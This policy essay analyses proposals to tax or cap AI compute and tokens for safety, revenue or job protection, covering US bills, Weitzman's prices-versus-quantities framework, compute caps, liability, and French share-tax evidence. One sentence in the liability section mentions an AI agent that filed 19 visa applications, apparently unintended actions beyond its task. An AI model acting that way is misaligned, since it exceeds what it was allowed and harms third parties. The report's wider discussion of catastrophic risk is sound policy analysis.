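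His other concession is harder to answer. A tax stops the least valuable work first. But as with Davidson's currency speculators, the companies willing to pay most may be the most dangerous, especially if the worry is AI that speeds up its own development. A laboratory that expects one experiment to make all its later research faster will pay $250 million for $100 million of compute, while a laboratory of the same size that is testing a model for hospitals may not. In that case only the hard cap would stop the more dangerous project.

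### Other plans for research compute

Few other recent proposals would tax research compute for safety reasons. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on the operations each company uses, but as a way to make AI more efficient. Faivre and Cen warn that if models were taxed above a certain size or amount of training compute, developers would reorganise their work around the cutoff. To address the dangers of very large models, they suggest taxing unusually high profits, though they accept that this would not put a price on any particular harmful act.

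People who want to restrict AI research more directly have mostly proposed limits rather than taxes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict both training compute and research into better algorithms. According to the draft, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold each year, so a limit on training alone would soon become ineffective.

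*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026), published in August, responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. The group's plan includes minimum shares of compute for harmless uses. A company might have to use 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety work, because a company that used the 25 percent to improve its models would have to publish the results, giving them to its competitors. The group lists taxes only as one possible way to influence these shares and suggests no rate.

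Under this rule, 5 percent of this year's $50 billion would leave OpenAI $2.5 billion for improving its models, half of what it spent on research compute in 2024. OpenAI could not pay to exceed the limit, as it could with a tax. But the allowance would grow with the company's total compute. If a laboratory had to cut its research share from 50 percent to 5 percent but its total compute kept tripling every year, its research compute would return to its old level in about two years. Under Calero's cap, the laboratory would need the government's permission to grow.

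## The case for taxing AI to raise revenue and slow job loss

Lawmakers drafting AI taxes mostly want to raise money for workers or to make employers automate more slowly. Neither aim requires a tax on research compute, and few of their bills mention catastrophic risk. But if a legislature passes an AI tax in the next few years, it will probably be of this kind.

The revenue argument for taxing AI is that if AI moves income from wages to company owners, tax revenue could shrink even as the economy grows. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports a worst-case estimate that job losses could cut tax revenue in developed countries by 15 percent.

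Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the extreme case. As Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, restate their result, the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output, is:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, and ε measures how much people cut back their work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and α rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the maximum falls from 46 percent of output to less than 10 percent.

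The jobs argument for taxing AI is that the tax system already favours machines over workers. According to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the effective US tax rate is 25.5 percent on labour and 5 percent on software and equipment. For example, an employer pays payroll tax on a bookkeeper's wages but not on the AI tokens that replace her. Bill Gates wants to tax tokens and robots for this reason. OnLabor describes the price of a token as, in effect, the wage for machine labour.

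### What Casar's bill would charge

The main token tax before the US Congress is H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House on 6 August. It would apply to certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on.

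According to its summary, PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* would make each company pay the larger of two amounts every year, either 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of what it charges for AI services, including some deals with affiliated companies. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent on the U-4 measure, which also counts people who have given up looking for work. The tax would start a year after the bill became law, and some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

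In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said he chose two measures so that companies couldn't escape the tax by redefining a token. The token measure gives the larger amount only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI sales. A company that sells $10 billion of AI services and processes $12 billion worth of tokens would owe $300 million on sales or $240 million on tokens, so it would pay $300 million. If it then used another $10 billion worth of tokens for its own research, it would pay $440 million, based on tokens.

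That example assumes the tax covers internal use. PolicyRisk's summary refers to tokens that companies process, but Casar's press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), refers to tokens they sell. If the bill covers all processed tokens, it would reach work that a tax on customers' API calls would miss, although officials would have to estimate a price for tokens that nobody bought. Even then, the extra research in the example adds only $140 million in tax, or 1.4 percent of the research's value, which would hardly slow a frontier laboratory.

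For open-weight models, the company that deploys the model would pay the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. All the revenue would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to create jobs in areas such as childcare and housing.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, said that the tax would raise little if the predictions of mass job loss are wrong. That is sensible for a tax meant to insure workers, but it is a weakness if the tax is meant to slow dangerous AI development, because the rates would stay at 2 and 3 percent for as long as people kept their jobs, however dangerous the models became.

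### Who would be exempt from other token taxes

In May the investor Mark Cuban proposed charging commercial AI providers a fixed tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. He would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices, Digital Today reported. He expects the tax to raise about $10 billion a year to reduce the federal debt and to make large operators more efficient, according to TodayOnChain's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. At a rate below 50 cents, raising $10 billion would require taxing more than 20 quadrillion tokens a year.

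Cuban's charge per token would stay the same if token prices fell, while Casar's percentage tax would collect less per token. But the exemption would give customers a reason to switch to open-weight models, which no provider can withdraw once people have copied them.

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on tokens. At their example rate of 10 percent, $1 of tokens would incur 10 cents of tax. The country where the customer uses the model would collect the tax, wherever the model runs. This would give countries with no AI companies a share of the revenue and make the tax harder to avoid by moving servers.

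They would tax only final consumption, following the economists Korinek and Lockwood. The two rely on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government raising revenue should tax what people finally consume and avoid distorting how firms produce things. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday would pay the tax, but an insurer that uses the same model to process claims would not.

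Korinek and Lockwood think compute taxes make sense mainly at a later stage, when AI systems own much of the economy's capital and use its output for purposes that benefit no human. Taxes on what people consume would then no longer reach that wealth. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent.

Exempting businesses may make sense for raising revenue, but it removes most of the tax's power to slow automation. Irwin and colleagues want taxation to stop favouring AI over workers, yet they exempt the employers who choose between the two. Korinek and Lockwood would also exempt AI development, the activity Calero most wants to tax, from compute taxes. However, they say they are analysing only revenue and leaving aside taxes meant to correct harms such as existential risk.

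### Where the proposals stand

None of the main federal proposals is recorded as having moved past referral to a committee. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes most of them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) and PolicySoup's *Impose an excise tax on systemically important AI activity* (2026) cover the Sanders bill, and Bramwell's *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) covers Kelly's.

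| Sponsor | What the tax would fall on | Last recorded step in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Casar, H.R. 10044 | 2% of token value or 3% of AI sales, whichever is larger | Sent to two House committees in August |
| Sen. Sanders, S. 4825 | A one-time 50% of the stock of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue | Sent to the Senate Finance Committee in June |
| Rep. Salinas, H.R. 10102 | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in data centres above 1 megawatt | Introduced in August |
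| Sen. Wyden, draft | The gross receipts of data centre operators | White paper in August |
| Sen. Kelly, Make AI Work for Americans Act | AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies | Introduced in September |

The bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again.

Two of these taxes would affect developers in ways that aren't obvious from their headline rates. The Salinas tax would raise a projected $1.76 billion a year, but it would add only about 1.5 cents to a $2 chip-hour, because an AI chip and its cooling draw roughly 1.5 kilowatts. The Sanders tax would not raise the price of a token, but a company that issued new shares would have to give the government half of the additional equity, which could make it much more expensive for a laboratory to buy chips with investors' money.

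Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64 percent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Politicians disagree about such taxes. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) quotes Republican senator Mike Rounds, who fears that a tax would slow AI in the United States and move it to China. Senator Josh Hawley called the push for AI taxes "not bad".

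The closest the US government has come to taxing AI is President Trump's deal with the chip companies Nvidia and AMD. According to Straight Arrow News' *‘ULTIMATE wealth tax’*, the government gets 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China, in connection with export licences. The deal was estimated to raise up to $3 billion in a year. It makes each sale less profitable, but it also gives the government a financial reason to keep approving exports.

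### Slowing automation on purpose

Some economists want a tax because it would slow automation, regardless of how much revenue it raised. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks governments should consider taxing compute for this purpose and called the idea "a sensible policy lever" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026).

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might automate so fast that they hurt even their own profits. Laid-off workers spend less. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but its competitors bear most of the lost sales.

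In their model, a job costs w in wages and AI does the same work for c, so the company saves s = w − c. The worker recovers a share η of the lost income through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated job therefore costs the industry ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales. With N similar companies, the one that automates bears only ℓ/N of that loss. A factor k sets how quickly jobs become harder to automate. The share of jobs automated is then:

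What each company chooses: (s − ℓ/N) / k

What would give all the companies the most profit: (s − ℓ) / k

In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers recover 30 percent of their lost income, and they spend half their income in the industry. If the wage is $50,000, a company saves $35,000 on each job it automates, and the industry loses $17,500 in sales. With seven companies, the one that automates loses $2,500 of those sales and its competitors lose the other $15,000. If k equals the wage, each company automates 65 percent of its jobs. All seven would earn more if they all stopped at 35 percent, but no company gains by stopping alone.

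A tax of $15,000 per automated job would correct this, because each company would then face the full loss. A universal basic income would not, because it raises a company's sales by the same amount whether or not the company automates. A tax on profits would not either, because the choice that earns a company the most before a 20 percent tax also earns it the most afterwards. If the goal is to slow automation, this is a reason not to rely on the broader taxes on capital income that the Tax Policy Center prefers. But the Tax Policy Center is mainly concerned with the federal debt, and those taxes may well be better for that.

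The corrective tax in this example equals the cost of the AI. Casar's starting rate of 3 percent would add $450 to that cost, or 3 percent of the corrective tax.

The theory depends heavily on η. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1, automation would increase demand, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to stay below 1 because past displaced workers suffered large, lasting falls in earnings. They cite more than 100,000 technology layoffs in 2025, over half of them linked mainly to AI. But Roll Call reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely.

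### A rate that follows wages

Choi and Connell's *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* starts from this uncertainty. Using an extended version of a leading model of automation, they find that an AI tax designed for a world where AI replaces workers does great damage if AI makes them more productive instead. A subsidy designed for a world where AI makes workers more productive does similar damage if AI replaces them.

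A hypothetical example shows why a fixed rate is risky. Suppose the right policy is a 10 percent tax if AI replaces workers and a 10 percent subsidy if it helps them. Economists often assume that the harm from a wrong rate grows with the square of the error. Doing nothing is off by 10 points in either case, so call that one unit of harm. If AI replaces workers, a fixed 10 percent tax does no harm, which is one unit better than doing nothing. If AI helps workers, the tax is off by 20 points and does four units of harm, three more than doing nothing. The government would have to be more than 75 percent sure that AI replaces workers before the tax was better than doing nothing, and even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about whether it does.

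Choi and Connell propose a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidises it when they rise. It was the only policy they compared that improved welfare in both cases. They would first equalise the taxes on labour and capital, then add a national sales tax on AI use. An independent body would adjust the rate in line with changes in real wages or with unemployment caused by AI, and the rate could be negative.

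Casar's bill has a simpler version of this, with rates that rise with unemployment but never fall below 2 and 3 percent. Because the rates respond to unemployment of any kind, an oil shock could raise the tax on AI. Choi and Connell's version could avoid that problem by counting only unemployment caused by AI, but the independent body would then have to work out which jobs AI had eliminated.

For safety, a subsidy could be worse than no policy. If wages rose for several years while laboratories developed increasingly dangerous models, the government would be paying people to use more AI, and the extra sales would help fund that research. A tax meant to protect jobs may also be useful only for a limited time. Korinek and Lockwood cite a finding by Korinek and Stiglitz that steering technology to complement workers stops being effective once labour has lost most of its value.

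### Revenue against slowdown

Casar wrote in The American Prospect that an AI tax should slow job loss and pay for new jobs. The Tax Policy Center warns that such aims conflict. A tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down, because a sharp drop in AI use would leave little to tax.

The size of the conflict depends on elasticity. The table assumes that customers spend $100 billion a year on AI before the tax, that providers pass the whole tax on to them, and that elasticity is the same at every price.

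| Tax rate | Fall in use, elasticity 0.5 | Revenue | Fall in use, elasticity 2 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | $3.0 billion | 5.7% | $2.8 billion |
| 10% | 4.7% | $9.5 billion | 17% | $8.3 billion |
| 50% | 18% | $41 billion | 56% | $22 billion |
| 100% | 29% | $71 billion | 75% | $25 billion |
| 300% | 50% | $150 billion | 94% | $19 billion |

If customers respond weakly to higher prices, the tax raises a lot of revenue but must reach 300 percent to halve AI use. If they respond strongly, revenue peaks at a rate of 100 percent, and any higher rate slows AI use further but reduces revenue.

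Below that peak, raising the rate serves both aims. With an elasticity of 2, raising it from 10 to 50 percent more than doubles the revenue and more than triples the fall in use. So a government could go well beyond Casar's 3 percent before facing the conflict the Tax Policy Center describes. But the government would also lose some income tax if lower AI use slowed growth, so its total revenue would peak at a lower rate than the table suggests.

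### What a revenue tax could do for safety

A tax meant to raise revenue could still give the government a better view of what AI companies are doing. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check how many tokens their AI customers process. A cloud company would first try to verify the count from the model's outputs alone. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from the inside.

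According to Irwin and colleagues, cloud companies already record how much compute a customer uses and whether the work is inference or training. A tax or cap on research compute would need such records. The main gap is that some AI developers own their data centres. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to them, but then the company that owes the tax would audit itself.

Faivre and Cen argue that AI taxes can also fund regulators, as well as discourage harm. One percent of the revenue Cuban expects would be $100 million a year, enough to employ several hundred inspectors and engineers. Casar's bill would instead put all of its revenue into the jobs fund. It would authorise $20 million a year, possibly from that fund, for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, but PolicyRisk's summary lists no money for testing dangerous models.

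Relying on this revenue could also make it harder to slow AI later. If a tax on AI sales paid the wages of childcare workers and builders, a cap that halved those sales would halve the money for their jobs.

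## Objections from those who want no brake and those who want a cap

Two groups oppose a tax on AI for opposite reasons. One sees no good reason to slow AI down and thinks a tax would do a lot of damage. The other wants to stop the most dangerous development, and objects that anyone who can afford the tax could carry on.

### Compute as an input

Albrecht (2026) argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that a tax on computing is about as bad as a tax can be. It would make drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and medical imaging more expensive, since they all use compute. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), adds that higher costs would discourage small firms most and drive investment abroad.

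This objection rests on the Diamond–Mirrlees rule against taxing firms' inputs, which is also why Korinek and Lockwood exempt businesses. Suppose an insurer can check its claims for fraud with $100 of compute or $110 of clerks' time. A 20 percent tax on compute raises its price to $120, so the insurer hires the clerks. The economy then uses $10 more of resources to do the same work, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the insurance policy would have raised money without changing how the insurer checks claims.

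Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", a line that both Albrecht and Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quote with approval.

Albrecht also warns that a tax on inputs compounds. He says that a 10 percent tariff on imported car parts becomes a 30 percent tax on the finished car. That can happen if the government taxes the same value several times. Taxes of 10 percent on chip-hours, then on tokens, then on the finished software would add 33 percent to the software's price if compute were its only cost. A single 10 percent tax on compute would add only 2 percent to the cost of a product if compute made up a fifth of that cost.

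The larger cost would be slower growth. ITIF cites a forecast that American output per hour will grow by 1.4 percent a year until 2035, compared with over 3 percent in many years of the 1960s, and expects AI to help close the gap. If AI could raise growth to 3 percent and a tax delayed this by one year, output per hour would be about 1.6 percent lower in every later year. In a $30 trillion economy, that is nearly $500 billion a year. Anyone who wants a brake has to believe the delay is worth a cost on that scale.

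Albrecht even considers a subsidy, because companies that make or use more chips may teach others to do the same more cheaply, and they don't collect the full value of what others learn. But he distrusts arguments of this type, because anyone can assert that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everybody.

The rule against taxing inputs has an exception for inputs that harm other people. If the insurer's $100 of compute also did $15 of harm to other people, its true cost would be $115, and the clerks at $110 would be the cheaper choice. A $15 tax would lead the insurer to choose the clerks. Reason Foundation accepts that cigarette and carbon taxes work this way, but argues that computing is not a vice.

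That is a good reply to a tax on all computing, since most computing endangers nobody. It is weaker against a tax on research compute at a few frontier laboratories, which would affect a weather service only by delaying better models. ITIF and Reason Foundation are answering people who want to slow job losses or raise revenue. Neither discusses loss of control or biological weapons, so their argument counts against a safety tax only if those dangers are small.

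### A price or a limit

People who think the dangers are large may still prefer a cap to a tax. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974), the standard basis for comparing the two, shows that a government with perfect knowledge could use either, because every cap has a tax with the same effect. The choice matters when officials don't know what cutting back would cost companies. A cap limits how much compute a developer can use, whatever that costs the developer, while a tax sets the price of using more and leaves the amount uncertain.

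Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the resulting formula:

Advantage of a tax over a cap = σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the officials' error in estimating the cost of cutting back. The slope c is how fast that cost rises with each further unit of compute a developer gives up, and b is how fast the harm rises with each further unit it uses. A positive result favours the tax.

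Suppose that giving up a unit of compute costs the developer either 1 more or 1 less than officials expected, with equal odds, so that σ² is 1. The table shows the case where it costs 1 more. Each loss is the amount by which the combined cost to the developer and the public exceeds that of the best possible outcome. The losses are the same if it costs 1 less.

| | c = 2, b = 1 | c = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
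| Extra compute the developer should ideally use | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Extra compute it uses under a tax | 1/2 | 1 |
| Extra compute it uses under a cap | 0 | 0 |
| Loss under a tax | 1/24 | 2/3 |
| Loss under a cap | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Advantage of the tax | 1/8 | −1/2 |

With c = 2 and b = 1, the developer uses slightly too much compute under the tax, but the cap is worse. With c = 1 and b = 2, the developer uses three times as much extra compute as it should under the tax, and the harm rises steeply, so the cap is better.

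A catastrophe could make b very large. Suppose that only models above a certain size can help someone make a biological weapon. Near that size, a little more compute adds enormous harm. With c = 2 and b = 20, the formula gives −2.25, a strong case for a cap. Weitzman's own example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but it would be disastrous if too few came, so it is better to order the flights.

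Calero makes the same point about training runs. If a government wants no run above 10²⁷ operations, a tax is an indirect way to prevent them. Officials might guess that such a run is worth $2 billion to a laboratory and charge $3 billion for it. If the run is actually worth $5 billion, the laboratory pays the tax and trains the model. Calero adds that a cap has the opposite risk, because officials who set it too low could unintentionally devastate the industry.

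### A tax that rises with the harm

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, reply that Weitzman's result depends on the unnecessary assumption that the tax rate must be the same for every unit. They note that income tax rates already rise with income. A government could likewise tax each additional unit of compute at a rate equal to the harm it does, with a very high rate where the harm rises sharply. A cap is a crude version of such a tax, with a rate of zero up to the limit and an infinite rate above it.

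Weitzman had considered a full schedule of prices but thought it too complicated to draw up and keep current. That seems less of a problem with a few frontier laboratories than with thousands of factories. But Kaplow and Shavell's tax is harder to apply when the harm depends on what all the companies do together, because no company can know its rate until the others have reported. The tax therefore suits the danger of one very large training run better than the danger of the whole field advancing too fast.

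They also reject the common view that a cap is safer when nobody knows how great the harm will be, arguing that the government should tax the expected harm instead. Suppose a model becomes catastrophic at some size between 10 and 20 units of compute, with every size in that range equally likely, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Each unit beyond 10 adds a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, so the tax on it should be $1 trillion. No company would pay that, so all of them would stop at 10 units, as they would under a cap.

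This argument assumes that what makes a model dangerous has nothing to do with what makes it profitable. Kaplow and Shavell find that reasonable for pollution, since a chemical's effect on the body has little to do with the cost of filtering it out. The assumption is doubtful for AI, because a model that can do research without human help would be worth a great deal to its developer and might also be the most dangerous to build. Under a flat tax, the developer would then use more compute when it should use less. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that such a link favours a cap over a flat tax, but think a well-designed variable tax would still do better than either.

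### Limits that people have proposed

Proposals to cap AI are about as old as Slesinsky's tax. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a more detailed draft. The group expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025 that took about four times as many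 operations to train.

Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a quarter of their top speed, they would take about a month to reach the level that requires approval and about eight years to reach the level that is banned.

Weitzman's formula is one reason such a cap has to be international. Weitzman (2019) found in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* that when harm crosses borders, each government's best choice depends on its own costs and its own share of the harm. If b is 2 for the world and c is 1, a cap is best. But a country that suffers only a quarter of the harm has a b of 0.5 and would choose a tax.

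The bill in the US Congress that comes closest to a cap is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of it on 19 November. The bill would impose civil penalties on companies that broke its rules and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

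*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a later discussion draft that would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. A rival bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but it includes no such power over the pace of development.

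The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. A laboratory that triples its compute every year would have about five times as much compute by then.

A limit on capabilities has an advantage over a limit on compute because better algorithms don't weaken it. But somebody has to measure capabilities, including those of models that a company uses only internally. The AI Futures Project suggests combining scores from many tests and keeping some of the tests secret so that companies can't train for them. It also proposes a simpler rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least some number of months earlier, perhaps nine. An auditor could check the dates in the company's records.

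### The rate that nobody can calculate

Setting a tax equal to expected harm requires an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of thousands. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, roughly eight years of the world's output, and that frontier laboratories will spend $1 trillion on research compute before the danger passes. If every dollar of research compute adds the same risk, the right tax is as follows.

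| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Tax on each $1 of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | 1 cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 |
| 1 in 10 | $100 trillion | $100 |

The highest chance in the table is close to mainstream opinion, since many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, according to the draft agreement. Kaplow and Shavell's advice to tax expected harm doesn't settle how high the tax should be, because the result depends mostly on how much weight officials give the highest estimate. Giving all three rows equal weight would produce a tax of about $34 per dollar, which would end most research, while dismissing the highest estimate would reduce it to 50 cents.

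This is a serious problem for the tax, but a cap doesn't avoid it. Weitzman wrote that setting the right quantity takes the same information as setting the right price. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they chose a low limit for that reason. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews other proposals, whose limits vary widely. One would let a joint international laboratory train models using up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 25 times the size at which the draft agreement bans all training.

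The AI Futures Project's preferred system would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require each company to stay below, say, a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. At that limit, the risk from a single company could reach 11 percent over a year. The group concedes that such estimates are subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. The system also depends on the same probability estimate that officials would need in order to set the tax.

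A cap offers more certainty about the result than a tax does. Even if officials choose the wrong limit, they know how large a run they have allowed, whereas they find out what a tax rate allows only after companies have responded.

### Leaving the price to the courts

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, favours making developers liable for the harm their systems do. The developer and its insurer, who know more about the system than officials do, would then have to estimate the probability of an accident in advance, so officials would not. Kaplow and Shavell cite a proof that when harm is uncertain, strict liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it regardless of fault, works better than a flat tax or a cap.

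Liability suits this year's smaller incidents well. A charge of a few cents per action would hardly have affected an agent that filed 19 visa applications, but a developer that had to pay for the consequences would have a reason to prevent the next case. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Liability works much less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. The training run in the earlier example would earn $50 million and has one chance in 100,000 of causing $10 trillion of harm. A tax of $100 million would make the developer give it up. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, liability can cost it at most a tenth of the damage. Its expected loss is then only $10 million, so it goes ahead. Liability would also fail if the accident killed most people, because no courts would be left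 to enforce it.

Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could cover. *AI Cap-and-Trade* mentions another option: a company pays a deposit before it develops a model and gets it back with interest if the model causes no safety problems within a set time. The company can't escape payment by going bankrupt, but it still risks no more than the deposit. Officials would also have to decide how large the deposit should be.

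### Who gets the compute and who counts it

Supporters of a tax have two replies to those who prefer a cap. One is that a tax lets the most valuable work continue. Suppose two laboratories have the same cap, and the last unit of compute is worth $5 million to the first and $1 million to the second. Moving a unit from the second to the first would create $4 million of value without adding any compute, but the caps prevent it. Under a tax of $3 million per unit, only the first laboratory would use its last unit.

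A government could get the same benefit from a cap by letting companies trade their allowances. *AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Bornstein and Bedi, proposes such a system to make AI more efficient. It describes two ways to hand out allowances for free. One gives each company a fixed share of its past use, such as 90 percent, which rewards the largest users. The other lets a company's allowance grow with its output if the company meets an efficiency standard, so it doesn't fix the total number of allowances.

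Calero doubts that trading allowances suits AI, because a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, while an operation at a frontier laboratory may be far more dangerous than one at a start-up. Trading would also bring back the tax's main weakness, since the allowances would go to the highest bidder.

The other reply is that enforcing a cap requires measuring the same things as collecting a tax does. That is true of a limit on a company's total research compute. Calero suggests a rough check for either policy, which is to subtract the compute a company uses to serve customers from all the compute it owns. But the draft agreement would need much more than company records, including a search for existing chips, a register of new ones and inspectors with physical access to data centres.

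A cap on single training runs takes less measuring. Weitzman noted that some things are hard to measure on a scale but easy to test against a standard. For example, nobody can record how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open mine, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, an inspector might be able to tell that a run is far above 10²⁷ operations without knowing its exact size. But a company could stay under that limit by doing ten runs a tenth of the size, and to limit those too, officials would have to count all of its research compute.

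## How much trading the share taxes removed, and whose

No AI tax exists yet, but share trading offers some evidence of how strongly people respond to a friction tax, because governments have long taxed it and exchanges record every trade. The best case to study is France, which taxed some shares in 2012 and left similar ones untaxed.

### The French tax

Since 1 August 2012, France has taxed purchases of shares in companies headquartered in France and worth more than €1 billion on the market, wherever the buyer lives and wherever the trade takes place. President Nicolas Sarkozy announced the tax in January 2012 at 0.1 percent, and parliament passed it on 14 March. After François Hollande won the presidency, the National Assembly doubled the rate to 0.2 percent the day before the tax began. The first list covered 109 companies, according to *The Impact of the French Securities Transaction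 Tax on Market Liquidity and Volatility* (Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk, 2014).

The French tax exempts most trading. Market makers, the firms that quote buying and selling prices all day, pay nothing. Investors pay nothing on shares they buy and sell within the same day, or on most derivatives. A study by the French market regulator, AMF (2017), estimates that 80 to 90 percent of the shares traded are exempt. Because the tax leaves out same-day trades, which a friction tax should hit hardest, it tests only a mild version of what Keynes and Tobin wanted.

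Economists measure the effect of the tax by difference-in-differences. They subtract the change in trading of similar untaxed shares from the change in trading of the taxed shares over the same period. If trading fell by 15 percent in taxed shares and 5 percent in untaxed shares, they attribute a fall of about 10 percent to the tax. This works only if trading in both groups would have changed similarly without the tax, and if the tax did not affect trading in the untaxed shares.

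### From 30 percent down to 3

Estimates of how much trading the taxes removed differ by a factor of ten. The two most careful studies, *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2017) and *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022), both separate the most active shares from the rest. The most active shares belong to a programme in which the exchange, Euronext, pays rebates to fast trading firms that commit to quoting prices.

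| Estimate | Fall in trading of taxed shares | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Early studies | Up to 30% | Shortly before and shortly after 1 August |
| Official figure | About 10% | As above, with allowance for an unusual August |
| Colliard and Hoffmann | About 10% on average; 20% for less liquid shares, very little for the most active | June and July against September and October |
| Eichfelder and colleagues | 2.7 to 3.6% on average; 10.2 to 13.7% for less liquid shares, none for the most active | The winter before the law passed against September to December |

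Most of the gap comes from the choice of starting point. Investors knew for four and a half months that the tax was coming, and many bought early. From mid-March to the end of July, trading in the taxed shares was 7 percent higher than expected from the comparison group. In the last week of July, it rose by a further 11 percent for the most active shares and 26 percent for the others. In August, it dropped to 15 percent below its winter level because investors had already made some of that month's purchases.

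Suppose a share trades 100 units a day in winter, 107 in early summer while people buy ahead of the tax, and 97 from September. Trading has fallen by 9 percent since early summer but by 3 percent since winter. Eichfelder and colleagues show that this happened in France. They found a fall of 9.7 percent, almost exactly the official figure, when they compared trading after the tax with June and July, but no statistically significant lasting fall when they compared it with the winter.

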